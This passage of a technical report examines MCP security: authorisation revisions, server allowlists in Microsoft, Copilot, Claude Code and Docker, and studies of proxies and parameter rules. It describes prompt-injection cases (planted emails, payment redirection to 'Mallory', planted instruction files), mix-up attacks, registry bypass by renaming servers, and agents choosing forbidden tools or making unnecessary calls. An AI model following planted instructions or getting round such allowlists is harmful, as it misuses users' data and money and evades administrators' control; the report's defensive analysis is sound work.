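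OX's best evidence is that developers keep making the same mistake. LangFlow, GPT Researcher and LettaAI, three open-source AI projects, all exposed this command channel without cleaning the input, and many maintainers took weeks to respond to OX's reports. A change in the kits would protect every project that updated. According to the critical blog post flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX proposed four changes:

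- The kits would start only programs declared in a manifest, instead of running any command they receive.
- An allowlist of commands would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using commands with changeable parts.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

The allowlist of commands would probably help least. Many local servers start through general-purpose programs that can run almost any code, so a list that permits those programs blocks little. The dangerous mode looks more promising, because legitimate uses would still work and a developer who passed outside input into a command would at least have to notice the risk.

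If OX is right, the maintainers of the kits should fix the problem once for everybody, whereas if Anthropic is right, each application's developers must control who can influence the configuration. In practice, the developers of individual projects have issued their own patches. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no changes in the July 2026 revision to how applications start local servers. Organisations should therefore treat permission to add a local MCP server as permission to install and run a program.

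### How MCP's authorisation rules developed

MCP's authorisation rules address the separate question of whether a program may use a server on someone's behalf. The first version of the specification, from November 2024, had no such rules and left applications and servers to negotiate their own arrangements (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. The user logs in and approves access, and the program receives an access token, a string of characters it sends with each request. Model Context Protocol (2025) allowed an MCP server to issue these tokens itself. If users logged in through another company, the server also had to store that company's tokens securely and track which of its own tokens corresponded to them. This was a lot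 of responsibility for a single developer, who might be running the server as a side project.

Parecki (2025), who contributed to the change, explained that the protocol's June 2025 revision no longer required MCP servers to issue tokens or handle log-ins, because a dedicated authorisation server would do both. The revision also began to require applications to name the MCP server for which they want a token (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Without this requirement, a malicious server might receive a token that also worked on the company's file server.

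In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added consent in stages, so that an application can first request permission to read files and request permission to change them only when it needs to. The same revision recommended that applications identify themselves to an authorisation server by publishing a description at a web address. The July 2026 revision deprecated the older method, in which an application registered automatically with each new server.

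Most of the other authorisation changes in July 2026 tightened existing rules. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that one addresses "mix-up" attacks, which are a greater risk in MCP because a single application often deals with many servers. In these attacks, the application confuses two authorisation servers and sends a login code from the honest one to the malicious one. The application must now record which authorisation server should reply and compare it with the one named in the reply. It must also store its credentials separately for each authorisation server and register again if an MCP server switches to a different one.

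The protection against mix-ups is still incomplete because authorisation servers "should" include their name in the reply but don't have to. If a server omits its name and has never announced that it would include it, the application proceeds. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

### What authorisation settles

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current procedure. Suppose the office agent wants to search a remote file server for the first time:

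1. The agent's software sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and tells the software where to find the authorisation server and usually which scope the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as files:read.
2. The software opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for that one MCP server.
4. The software attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server must check that the token is valid and meant for it.

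This determines who may connect, on whose behalf, and with what broad permissions, but authorisation remains optional for servers. The rules cover only connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Local servers that use STDIO, the subject of the April dispute, should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine they run on. Astrix Security (2025) warned that MCP's early examples relied on keys that never expired and permitted far too much.

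The protocol's rules also do not protect against someone who buys an abandoned hostname, because a token is tied to the server's address, which the buyer now owns.

### What it leaves to the organisation

Scopes resemble a list of permissions, and the server's operator decides what each one covers. The files:write scope might let the office agent overwrite a contract as well as save a note. An operator can require different scopes depending on the values in a request, and Model Context Protocol allows a server to show an agent only the tools that the agent's scopes permit. An organisation that uses somebody else's server can't count on the operator having done either.

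Permissions also tend to accumulate. If the office agent has files:read and tries to change a document, the server rejects the request and specifies the missing scope. The agent's software should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, to keep the earlier permissions. When the agent goes back to searching, it can still change documents unless its software switches to a narrower token. Least privilege would require the software to give up the extra permission after the change.

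A token also doesn't show why the agent is making a call, so it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. If a planted email causes the office agent to overwrite a contract, the server accepts the request because the token is valid and has the right scope.

The maintainers acknowledge that these decisions lie outside the protocol. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". One of those principles is that applications "must" obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and the specification treats the word as binding only when it is in capital letters.

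The table shows how this divides the decisions about the office agent and a remote file server.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the server requires a token | The server's operator |
| Which server accepts a given token | The specification, which limits each token to one server |
| What files:write covers | The server's operator |
| Whether a person must approve a call | The developer of the agent's software, or the organisation through its settings |
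| Whether the agent may overwrite this contract today | The organisation |

An official MCP extension, which the MCP project describes as stable, now lets larger organisations grant access to servers centrally through their identity provider, the system that handles staff log-ins. Employees no longer have to approve each server separately, but the extension only controls access to a server and doesn't determine which calls are acceptable.

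To control access to individual tools, an organisation needs rules in the agent's software, in a proxy (a program that passes on or refuses each request), or on the server if it runs the server itself. The July 2026 revision makes the proxy easier to build. Every request to a remote server must now carry the tool's name in a header (a labelled line outside the main message), and servers reject requests whose header and message don't match. A proxy can therefore let the office agent search files but refuse its attempts to share them, without reading the whole message. The tool's name still doesn't show which file the agent is about to open.

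## Lists of permitted servers at Microsoft, GitHub and in Claude Code

An organisation that wants an allowlist of MCP servers needs a procedure for choosing the servers and software that enforces the list on every employee's machine. Microsoft has published the procedure it uses for its own staff. GitHub, Anthropic and Docker document the lists that their products enforce. These products differ in how they identify a server and combine rules.

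### How Microsoft approves a server

Microsoft's IT organisation and internal security team evaluate MCP servers in four layers, because a failure in any layer can make a useful server risky.

| Layer | What it covers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and agents | The software that picks servers and tools and asks for consent | A tool does something other than what its description promises, or the description changes and the software keeps trusting it. |
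| AI platform | The model and the software that runs it | An unvetted update changes the model's behaviour, or text in a tool's description steers it towards unsafe actions. |
| Data | Business data, files and credentials | The agent sends an outside server more than the task requires, or a broad, long-lived token opens other systems. |
| Infrastructure | The machines and networks that servers run on | A local server can read too much of the user's machine, or a server connects to places it has no reason to contact. |

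A review of the server's code would find only some of these problems. If the office agent sends its whole conversation to an outside file server with every search, the fault is in the agent's software, even if the server is not malicious.

A server gets onto Microsoft's list in four steps:

1. The server's owner declares what its tools do, what data it touches, how callers prove who they are, where it runs and who is on call when it fails. This declaration becomes the server's "contract".
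2. Reviewers check the server against the contract without running it. They also look for credentials left in the code, outdated components and tokens that permit too much or last too long.
3. Testers connect to the server as an agent would. They record its tool descriptions, try prompt injection, and check that destructive actions trigger a permission prompt and that the server can connect only to approved hosts.
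4. Microsoft publishes the server in its catalogue once the security, privacy and responsible AI reviews are complete.

Every server needs approval from more than one person and has a named owner and an approval record. Staff who build simple agents can choose trusted servers from the catalogue without their own review. Riskier connections require a service owner and the full set of reviews.

Even after a server is approved, the agent's software compares the server's tool descriptions with the approved contract when the agent connects. If the descriptions have changed, the software blocks the call and the server goes back for review. Under this procedure, the office agent in the earlier example could not use the unreviewed link-sharing tool, because the tool would not match the contract.

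If an approved server becomes a risk, Microsoft's staff can block its destructive actions while still allowing it to read, slow down an agent that makes too many calls, or cut the server off completely. They can cut it off either in the agent's software or at a gateway, a proxy that handles the traffic to many servers. The milder options matter because a team that can only shut a server down will probably hesitate when hundreds of colleagues rely on it.

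Parts of this procedure are still plans. Microsoft writes that it uses only vetted servers, but it "recommends" the gateway for remote servers and is still working towards logging every call end to end. It reports faster reviews and fewer unregistered servers but gives no figures for either.

### GitHub Copilot's two methods

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, gives customers two ways to restrict the MCP servers that its coding assistant Copilot may use. It recommends a managed settings file, which contains settings that an organisation imposes on its users' software and that users cannot override. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), the customer keeps the file in a private repository, and Copilot fetches it whenever a user logs in and refreshes it every hour. Since August 2026, customers have been able to include an allowlist and a blocklist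 of MCP servers in the file.

The other method is a custom registry, the organisation's own catalogue of servers. An administrator publishes the catalogue and then selects either "Allow all", which makes it a list of suggestions, or "Registry only", which is meant to block all servers not listed. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) compares the catalogue to a list of recommended vendors that a company may or may not enforce. Custom registries are still in preview, and GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes the feature as "not prioritized for development".

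The two methods recognise servers differently:

| What the software compares | Managed settings file | Custom registry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or ID | Yes | Yes | It comes from the user's own configuration. |
| Address of a remote server | Yes, with wildcards | No | The operator can change what runs there. |
| Command that starts a local server | Yes, exact match only | No | The same command may start a newer version. |

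GitHub considers matching by name or ID less secure because neither one establishes which program the agent will reach. If a company approves a file server called "office-files", a user could give that name to a different server in their configuration, on purpose or by accident, and the check would still pass. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* states that users can bypass the registry check by editing configuration files. An address or a start command is better evidence because the software uses it to reach or run the server. Copilot also converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them, so different spellings of the same address are treated alike.

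The managed settings file can have the same weakness, because it also accepts names. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) calls the name option a convenience and "not a security control". If an administrator copies a list of names from the registry into the file, users can't edit that list, but it still identifies servers by names that users choose.

An organisation may have several settings files, for example one from the central IT department and one installed on each device. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* sets out how Copilot combines them. A server can run only if every allowlist permits it and no blocklist blocks it. If no file defines an allowlist, Copilot permits every server that isn't blocked. An empty allowlist stops every server except GitHub's built-in ones, which are also exempt from blocklists, so a customer can't use these lists to turn them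 off.

If an organisation has set up both a registry and a managed allowlist, recent versions of the code editor VS Code follow the allowlist for servers that the editor itself manages, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. A server on the allowlist can run even if it is missing from the registry, and a server in the registry can't run unless it is also on the allowlist.

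### Claude Code's lists and fixed server set

Anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server unless an administrator restricts this. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes two lists, allowedMcpServers and deniedMcpServers, which have the same names as GitHub's and also match servers by name, address or start command. The next table shows what each list does when it is undefined, empty or filled in.

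| List | Not defined | Empty | Filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed servers | Every server may load. | No server may load, with some exceptions. | Only matching servers may load, with the same exceptions. |
| Denied servers | Nothing is off limits. | Nothing is off limits. | Matching servers can't load. |

If an administrator removes the last entry from the allowlist but keeps the list, Claude Code blocks nearly all servers. The exceptions are mainly servers that the organisation itself provides and those built into Claude Code. Deleting the whole list permits all servers. This difference between an empty and an undefined allowlist is easy to get wrong.

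Claude Code checks the denied list first, as it does with its permission rules, and then the allowed list. If the allowed list contains any address, a remote server must match a listed address, and matching a name is no longer enough. Likewise, if the list contains any start command, a local server must match a listed command. An administrator who adds a single address to a list of names therefore blocks all the remote servers that the names used to allow, unless they match that address.

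Claude Code users can add to the organisation's allowed list unless the administrator also turns on a lock called allowManagedMcpServersOnly. Without the lock, Claude Code combines the organisation's list with the lists in users' own settings and permits a server that appears on any of them. Copilot permits a server only if every list permits it. The settings have the same names in both products, so a company could copy its strict Copilot list into Claude Code and end up with a list that its employees can extend. Anthropic explains that if no administrator has defined an allowed list, every server that isn't on a denied list normally loads, even with the lock on.

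Users can always block servers for themselves, with or without the lock. This is sensible because an employee who blocks a company server they distrust can only reduce what the agent can do.

The strictest option is a fixed set of servers. The administrator installs a file called managed-mcp.json on each machine, and this file defines every permitted server, including its address or start command. Users can't add other servers, but they can block servers in the set. A file that defines no servers turns MCP off almost entirely. The main exceptions are servers supplied by the application that started Claude Code, such as the connectors in Anthropic's desktop app, which administrators control elsewhere.

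When Claude Code checks a local server against the allowed list, it compares the command and its arguments but not the environment variables, which are additional settings passed to the program when it starts. An organisation that wants to control those too has to define the server in the fixed set.

The fixed set gives everyone the same servers, whereas an allowed list installs nothing, so each user still has to add the approved servers. As a middle option, an administrator can provide remote servers to all users while letting them keep their own.

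### Which servers load under a published configuration

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample configuration with six allowed entries and three denied ones. The allowed entries are:

- remote servers from GitHub Copilot and Sentry, each identified by its address
- remote servers at mcp.example.com and at any address ending in internal.example.com
- a local file server, restricted by its start command to the folder in which the user is working
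- a local Python program called approved-server.py

The denied entries are any server named "dangerous-server", a local package called unapproved-package, and all addresses under untrusted.example.com. The table shows how these rules apply to seven servers a user might try to connect.

| Server | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry's server at mcp.sentry.dev | Loads | Its address is on the allowed list. |
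| A server at files.internal.example.com | Loads | A wildcard covers the address. |
| A server at files.example.net that the user has named "sentry" | Does not load | The list contains addresses, so the name doesn't count. |
| The local file server, started for the current folder | Loads | The command matches exactly. |
| The same file server, started for the whole disk | Does not load | The last argument is different. |
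| A server at mcp.example.com that the user has named "dangerous-server" | Does not load | The denied name overrides the allowed address. |
| The local package unapproved-package | Does not load | Its start command is on the denied list. |

Exact matching suits an allowlist better than a blocklist, as the file server shows. GitHub's sample configuration for Copilot blocks the exact command that starts this server with access to the whole disk, but the entry doesn't cover a command that gives it almost as much access. Anthropic's sample permits one exact command and blocks any variation.

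Two of the three denied entries have no effect as long as the allowed list stays as it is. Neither unapproved-package nor an address under untrusted.example.com matches an allowed entry, so Claude Code would refuse both anyway. The two entries become useful if users can extend the allowed list, because a denied entry overrides an allowed one. Anthropic calls the sample a "hard allowlist", but it doesn't include the lock, so if a company copied it unchanged, employees could extend the list.

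The entry for "dangerous-server" provides little protection, since users choose the server names. In current versions of Claude Code, an address entry with a full hostname and no port number covers only the standard port, so an administrator who wants to block a host entirely must write an entry that covers every port.

### Docker's policy language

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, uses rules instead of two lists. Administrators write these rules in a policy language called Cedar, and the rules apply to agents that reach MCP servers through Docker's gateway. Docker's *MCP access policies* explains that the gateway refuses a request unless a "permit" rule matches it, and that a matching "forbid" rule overrides every permit.

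This rule lets agents call the tools of a server registered as office-files:

```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when { resource in MCP::Server::"office-files" };
```

If it is the only rule, the policy is an allowlist with one entry, and the gateway refuses everything else, including requests to register a server.

The same language can express a blocklist. The administrator starts with a permit that has no conditions and then adds prohibitions:

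```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when { resource in MCP::Server::"office-files" };
```

Agents may now do anything except call the tools of office-files. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because a prohibition always overrides a permission. The first line reverses the default for every server, so an administrator reviewing a long policy should look for that line first.

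Docker separates registering a server from using it. When a developer registers a server, a rule can require both an approved name and an approved address. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway identifies the server by its registered name, which is reliable only if the registration rule has tied it to an address. This solves the problem with names in GitHub's registry, provided the administrator writes both rules.

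Withdrawing a server also takes two kinds of rule: one rule that forbids new registrations of its address, and others that forbid its use under every name developers have already given it. If the administrator writes only the first, existing registrations continue to work.

Administrators can also set rules for individual tools, such as permitting only those labelled read-only or requiring confirmation for the rest. The labels can be false, but Docker treats an unlabelled tool as one that can make changes. A confirmation request doesn't show the parameters of the call, and it goes to the agent's own software, which may answer it automatically if nobody is watching. Docker advises administrators to forbid any operation that must never run.

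Refusal by default applies only to users for whom the organisation has activated policy enforcement. For everyone else, the gateway permits all MCP activity.

### When an approved server changes

All these products identify a server by its address or start command when they admit it, but neither determines what the server will do later. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without changing the address. The risk from a local server depends on how the administrator writes the command. GitHub's sample allowlist includes a browser automation server whose command ends in "@latest". That entry permits every new release as soon as its developers publish it, even if nobody at the company has looked at it.

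The usual remedy is to pin the version by naming an exact one in the command. Copilot and Claude Code both compare commands exactly, so an entry for version 1.4.2 doesn't match a command that specifies version 1.4.3. The company can review the new release before changing the entry.

However, a pinned server doesn't receive security fixes either. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents are drawing on their training data to install deprecated servers with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. Pinning one of these servers would preserve its flaws. Someone therefore has to watch for fixes to every pinned server, review each new version, and stop using a server when its developers abandon it. This is considerable work for a company with hundreds of servers.

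Companies can't pin a remote server that somebody else operates. The closest substitute is Microsoft's comparison of tool descriptions, which would detect a new tool or a rewritten description but not a change in the code behind an unchanged description. If the office agent's file server began keeping a copy of every document it found, the description of its search tool could still match the one that was reviewed.

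Limiting what a server can reach reduces the damage from a change the review missed. Copilot's managed settings can force local servers to run in a sandbox, and Microsoft runs its own servers in containers with narrow access to files and networks. In Docker's product, local servers run outside the agent's sandbox, directly on the user's machine, so Docker shows administrators how to forbid them.

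### Servers that nobody approved

A list restricts only the applications that enforce it. Cloudflare's *MCP governance* (2026) uses the term "Shadow MCP" for employees running unmanaged local servers against sensitive internal systems. GitHub (2026) warns that "any client that sits outside your policy is a gap". VS Code, for example, can run Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex as well as Copilot, but Claude and Codex do not enforce Copilot's managed settings. VS Code disables both by default when such settings apply. If an administrator allows them, the two agents run without Copilot's server lists.

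Copilot's cloud agent has a smaller gap. The lists don't cover servers that a repository defines in its custom agent profiles, so GitHub advises customers to use the firewall to block the domains those servers need to start.

Strict lists can make the problem worse. An employee who needs a tool this afternoon and faces three reviews has a good reason to try an application that has no list. It is hard to know how often this happens because a company can't count servers it hasn't detected. Poor communication probably adds to the problem. When a new rule blocks a server that someone already uses in Claude Code, the server disappears from their list without explanation, and Anthropic tells administrators to warn people beforehand. Microsoft's approach seems better. An employee who connects to an unapproved server gets a reminder and a link to register it, so the security team learns about the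 server and the employee has a way to get it approved.

Coding agents, as well as employees, can add unapproved servers, as Zorz's report on those agents shows. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described in October 2026 how a planted instruction file could lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code, which could register an MCP server. If the agent's software checks an enforced allowlist before loading a server, as Claude Code does, a server that isn't on the list can't load, whether an employee or an agent registered it.

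Vendors recommend a central gateway for servers outside the lists. Cloudflare sells one that lets administrators decide which employees may reach which servers, from what kind of device, and which tools they may use. The gateway logs every request that passes through it. Because a local server on a laptop can exchange messages with the agent without using the gateway, Cloudflare recommends remote servers, which are easier to monitor.

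That advice conflicts with pinning. A company can pin the version of a local server but has difficulty monitoring it, while it can easily monitor a remote server run by an outsider but has no way to pin the version. It can do both by hosting its own copy of a reviewed server behind the gateway, if the operator makes the code available and the company is willing to maintain it. The company also has to stop agents from connecting directly to other servers, or the gateway will capture only the traffic of people who follow the rules.

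An inventory can reveal servers that are missing from the list. Claude Code can record the names of the servers and tools that people use, so an administrator can base the list on actual use. Microsoft wants to combine information from laptops, code repositories, editors, its gateway and its tools for building simple agents, and match each server to an owner. In what it calls the ideal state, software would detect an unknown server, open a registration entry, notify the likely owner and block direct calls until the server had passed its review. Microsoft is still working towards this, although it develops both VS Code and Copilot Studio, where many of its employees' agents connect to servers.

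## Experiments with tool rules enforced outside the model

A server list determines which programs an agent can reach. The organisation must also limit which of those programs' tools each agent uses and what it does with them. The easiest way is to write the limits into the model's instructions. Researchers have measured how well this works and have tested software that enforces the limits instead.

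### A written allowlist compared with a proxy

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tests both methods on the same 200 tasks. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, each tagged with an area such as payments, analytics or identity. In every task, the agent is allowed to use tools from only one area, but the tool that best fits the request belongs to another. For example, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

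The tasks come in four groups of 50. Some name the forbidden operation, some only imply it, some claim special authority, and some start with a harmless request that leads into a forbidden one. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time, under one of three conditions:

- With no instruction, it saw the tools of both areas and nothing about which ones it could use.
- With a written allowlist, it saw the same tools and a prompt that named every permitted tool and forbade the rest.
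- With the proxy, it saw only the permitted tools.

The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No instruction | Written allowlist | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written allowlist helped every model, but by very different amounts. With it, Llama almost never chose a forbidden tool, while Qwen still did in more than a third of the tasks. When a task only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose a forbidden tool 58% of the time with the allowlist and 52% without it. Haiku was most vulnerable to claims of authority, which succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction and 22% with the allowlist.

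The rates without an instruction don't measure disobedience, because nobody had told the models that any tool was off limits. Uppala's abstract mistakenly presents these rates as if the models had been told.

The allowlist rates may also be too high, because Uppala's software forced the model to choose a tool. An analytics agent that received the refund request could obey the allowlist only by picking an unrelated tool. Uppala also tested the models on 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, this time letting them decline. With the written allowlist, Haiku called no tool 99% of the time, Qwen 35% and Llama 13%. Uppala doesn't report how many of the remaining calls went to forbidden tools, so this test can't replace the main result, but it suggests that Haiku's rate would be below 11.5% in practice.

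Rates like these also depend on how the researcher counts failures. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether false notices in an agent's memory would lead 29 hosted models to delete files. The same 14,294 trials give an average failure rate of 1.2% if only deletions aimed at the protected folder or something inside it count, 12.9% if deletions of a folder that contains it also count, and 20.2% if any deletion counts. The paper's first version gave only the lowest figure. Leong has since corrected this and withdrawn several other claims.

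Instructions seem to work better when nobody is attacking. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, most of them newer than Uppala's, ordinary requests in eight areas that involve private data. An agent asked for a bank balance, for example, might also fetch the transaction history. All seven models called more tools than they needed, with about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request on average, although the researchers read each request very literally. Precise requests led to almost no unnecessary calls. For less precise requests, a prompt that listed exactly the right tools cut unnecessary calls substantially, and the models still made the necessary ones. The experimenters knew which tools each request needed, but an organisation usually doesn't.

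### How attribute-based access control works

Uppala's proxy uses attribute-based access control. Under this method, software decides on a request by comparing properties of whoever makes it with properties of the thing they want to use, so an administrator doesn't have to list every tool for every agent. The proxy applies it in four steps:

1. An administrator tags each tool with one or more areas, and writes a policy file that states which areas each role may use.
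2. When the agent's software asks for the list of tools, it sends a signed token that states the agent's role.
3. The proxy verifies the token and returns only the tools whose tags match the role.
4. When the model proposes a call, the proxy checks the tool's tags again before it forwards the call.

Claiming to be the finance chief doesn't work, because the proxy takes the role from the token and ignores the conversation. The analytics agent never receives the refund tool, so its model can't choose it.

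The zero in the table therefore follows from the proxy's design. If the tags and the software are correct, every run would have given zero whichever model Uppala had used, so the result gives no new information about the models.

Step 4 matters because hiding a tool doesn't disable it, as PortSwigger also warns. A model can invent the name of a hidden tool or find it in planted text. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites research in which scripts bypassed filters that only hid tools. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a company gateway with the same double check. The gateway shows each caller only the tools that the caller's groups may use, and it recomputes that list at every call instead of trusting the tool name the model sends.

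In a test on a single machine, the proxy typically took only 1.5 milliseconds to return the list of tools. Uppala estimates that a written allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to every request.

The proxy's effect on legitimate work is less clear. Uppala gave each model 140 harmless tasks, and the proxy refused none of the permitted calls. But a shorter list of tools changed the models' choices. Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the written allowlist to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku stayed below 20% under every condition, so this was a poor test of how the proxy affects a capable agent.

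An agent may also call other tools when the one it needs is hidden. On the 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, Llama behind the proxy declined to call a tool only 29% of the time. Otherwise it called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job, and such a call can still have side effects.

Uppala lists three threats that the proxy doesn't cover: a stolen signing key, an attacker who controls the registry and writes malicious tool descriptions, and an agent that passes work to another agent with broader permissions. The tags are also coarse, so an agent with the payments tag may use every payments tool, for any recipient and any amount.

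### Rules about the values in a call

Leong tested a monitor outside the model that let an agent delete files only within the folder named in a signed permission. The monitor stopped all 83 attempts by agents to delete something outside the folder. But in 31 of 42 other trials, a confused deputy with a valid permission caused deletions inside the folder, which the monitor allowed because they were within the permission.

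*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) narrows the permission itself. Its example is a payment tool, send_money(recipient, amount). A user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and the agent comes across planted instructions to pay Mallory instead. An allowlist of tools can't block the payment to Mallory without also blocking the one to BillPay, because both use send_money.

ToolFence writes a rule for the task before the agent reads any outside text. A separate model receives only the user's request and tool definitions that the operator has reviewed. It works out which tools the task needs and where each sensitive value must come from. In this example, the rule permits one call to send_money, with BillPay as the recipient and 100 as the amount. Ordinary software then checks each proposed call against the rule.

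| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| send_money(BillPay, 100) | Runs | Both values match the request. |
| send_money(Mallory, 100) | Refused | The recipient doesn't match. |
| send_money(BillPay, 900) | Refused | The amount doesn't match. |
| send_money(BillPay, 100), a second time | Refused | The rule permits one payment. |

The planted text can still persuade the agent to propose a payment to Mallory, but nothing the agent reads can change the rule.

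Often the user doesn't state the value. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, for example, the rule requires the recipient's account number to come from that file, as the agent read it during the current session. A number from an email fails the check, and so does any payment before the agent has opened the file. The agent can choose values that carry no authority, such as the wording of a search.

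The separate model can't predict every step. If a user asks the agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive, the first set of rules may leave out the search of the drive. ToolFence then refuses the search and records it as a proposal, and a reviewing model decides whether the user's request calls for it. If the reviewer approves, ToolFence adds a rule, and the agent has to propose the call again.

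Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four collections of attacks. The table gives their results for agents running on Qwen3-max. Each cell shows the figure without a defence, followed by the figure with ToolFence.

| Test and type of attack | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text planted in tool results | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
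| ASB: planted text and false memories | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

ToolFence slightly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Under attack, the agent completes more tasks with ToolFence than without it, because it gets a refusal and can go back to what the user wanted.

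Two other defences, CaMeL and AttriGuard, also reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, so ToolFence's advantage there is that it interferes less with the agent's work. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 43.1% of the tasks when there was no attack. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo tasks, a run took 6.3 seconds on average without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

The best evidence for rules on parameters comes from a test in which researchers switched off parts of ToolFence and ran the ASB attacks against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B. With everything on, 5.1% of attacks succeeded. Without the checks on values, 24.0% succeeded, with the checks on tools still running. Switching off the later approvals hardly affected security, but it cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence. Rules fixed at the start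 and never extended seem too rigid for real tasks.

In one banking task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The number came from the user, as the rule required, so ToolFence allowed the payment. No check on where a value came from can catch this, because someone had deceived the user rather than the agent.

The other failure is the 29.4% result on AgentLAB. These attacks spread their instructions over several records, such as search results, emails and calendar entries, until the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. The reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad. The attackers prepared these texts in advance against a different model, so an attacker who could adapt to ToolFence would probably do better.

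### Rules about combinations of tools

A rule for each call still misses harm that arises from several calls together. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends web requests. An organisation may have good reasons to permit both, but an agent with both can read an internal document and send its contents to an outside server without violating either tool's policy. This combination underlies Willison's "lethal trifecta", and it doesn't have to involve an attacker. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, cite an analysis of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

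In their system, every tool has a policy in a standard form. Before a session starts, software combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested, taking the strictest value for each property.

| Property of a tool | Value for the whole session |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data it handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted) | The highest level of any tool |
| Ban on sending its data outside | In force if any tool has it |
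| Security controls (allow, restrict or deny) | The strictest setting of each control |
| Network zones in which it may run | Only the zones that all the tools share |
| Maximum length of a session | The shortest |

Each policy also states whether the tool can send data out of the organisation. If the session's level is Confidential or higher and any of its tools can send data out, the software refuses the whole set. In the example, the file reader is Confidential, and the web tool is Public and can send data out. A session with both tools would be Confidential, so the agent can't have both.

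Adding a tool cannot loosen the result, because the highest level can't fall and the shared zones can't grow. So a reviewer who has approved one set of tools only has to consider what a new tool adds.

However, the software has to check the whole set of tools, not just each pair. Suppose three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Any two share a zone, but no zone is allowed for all three.

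The system has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have clearance for the session's highest level, so a Public tool can't take part in a Confidential session even if no data leaves the organisation. Taint mode drops this requirement, so tools of different levels can work together. The session still keeps the highest level, and the ban on sending sensitive data out still applies.

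Schneider and colleagues wrote 16 policies for a catalogue of 32 tools, 22 of them modelled on a coding agent's tools. They then calculated the result for every possible pair and triple of policies.

| Combinations | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| 560 triples | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These percentages depend on the mix of tools in the catalogue and don't show how much real work the system would block. Of the 16 policies, 12 keep data inside the organisation and four can send it out. In taint mode, any two of the 12 can be combined, which gives 66 permitted pairs. Three of the outbound policies handle only public data and can be combined with one another, which gives three more. The system refuses every other pair. A catalogue with fewer outbound tools would have a lower refusal rate under the same rules.

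The tool for reading files is Confidential and the tool for searching the web is Public and outbound, so in either mode, a coding agent can't read the code and look up an error message online in the same session. In clearance mode, it also can't read files and run commands in the same session, because running commands is Restricted. The email policy can't be combined with any other in either mode, so the office agent, which searches files and sends mail, would never start.

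The researchers recommend splitting such work into smaller sessions and refining labels that are too coarse. They argue that an organisation can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task but can't take back a leak. This is true, but such rules, like strict server lists, can drive employees to unapproved software. Splitting the work can also cause a leak if one session saves a summary of a confidential file without the file's label, because the next session will treat the summary as harmless and may upload it.

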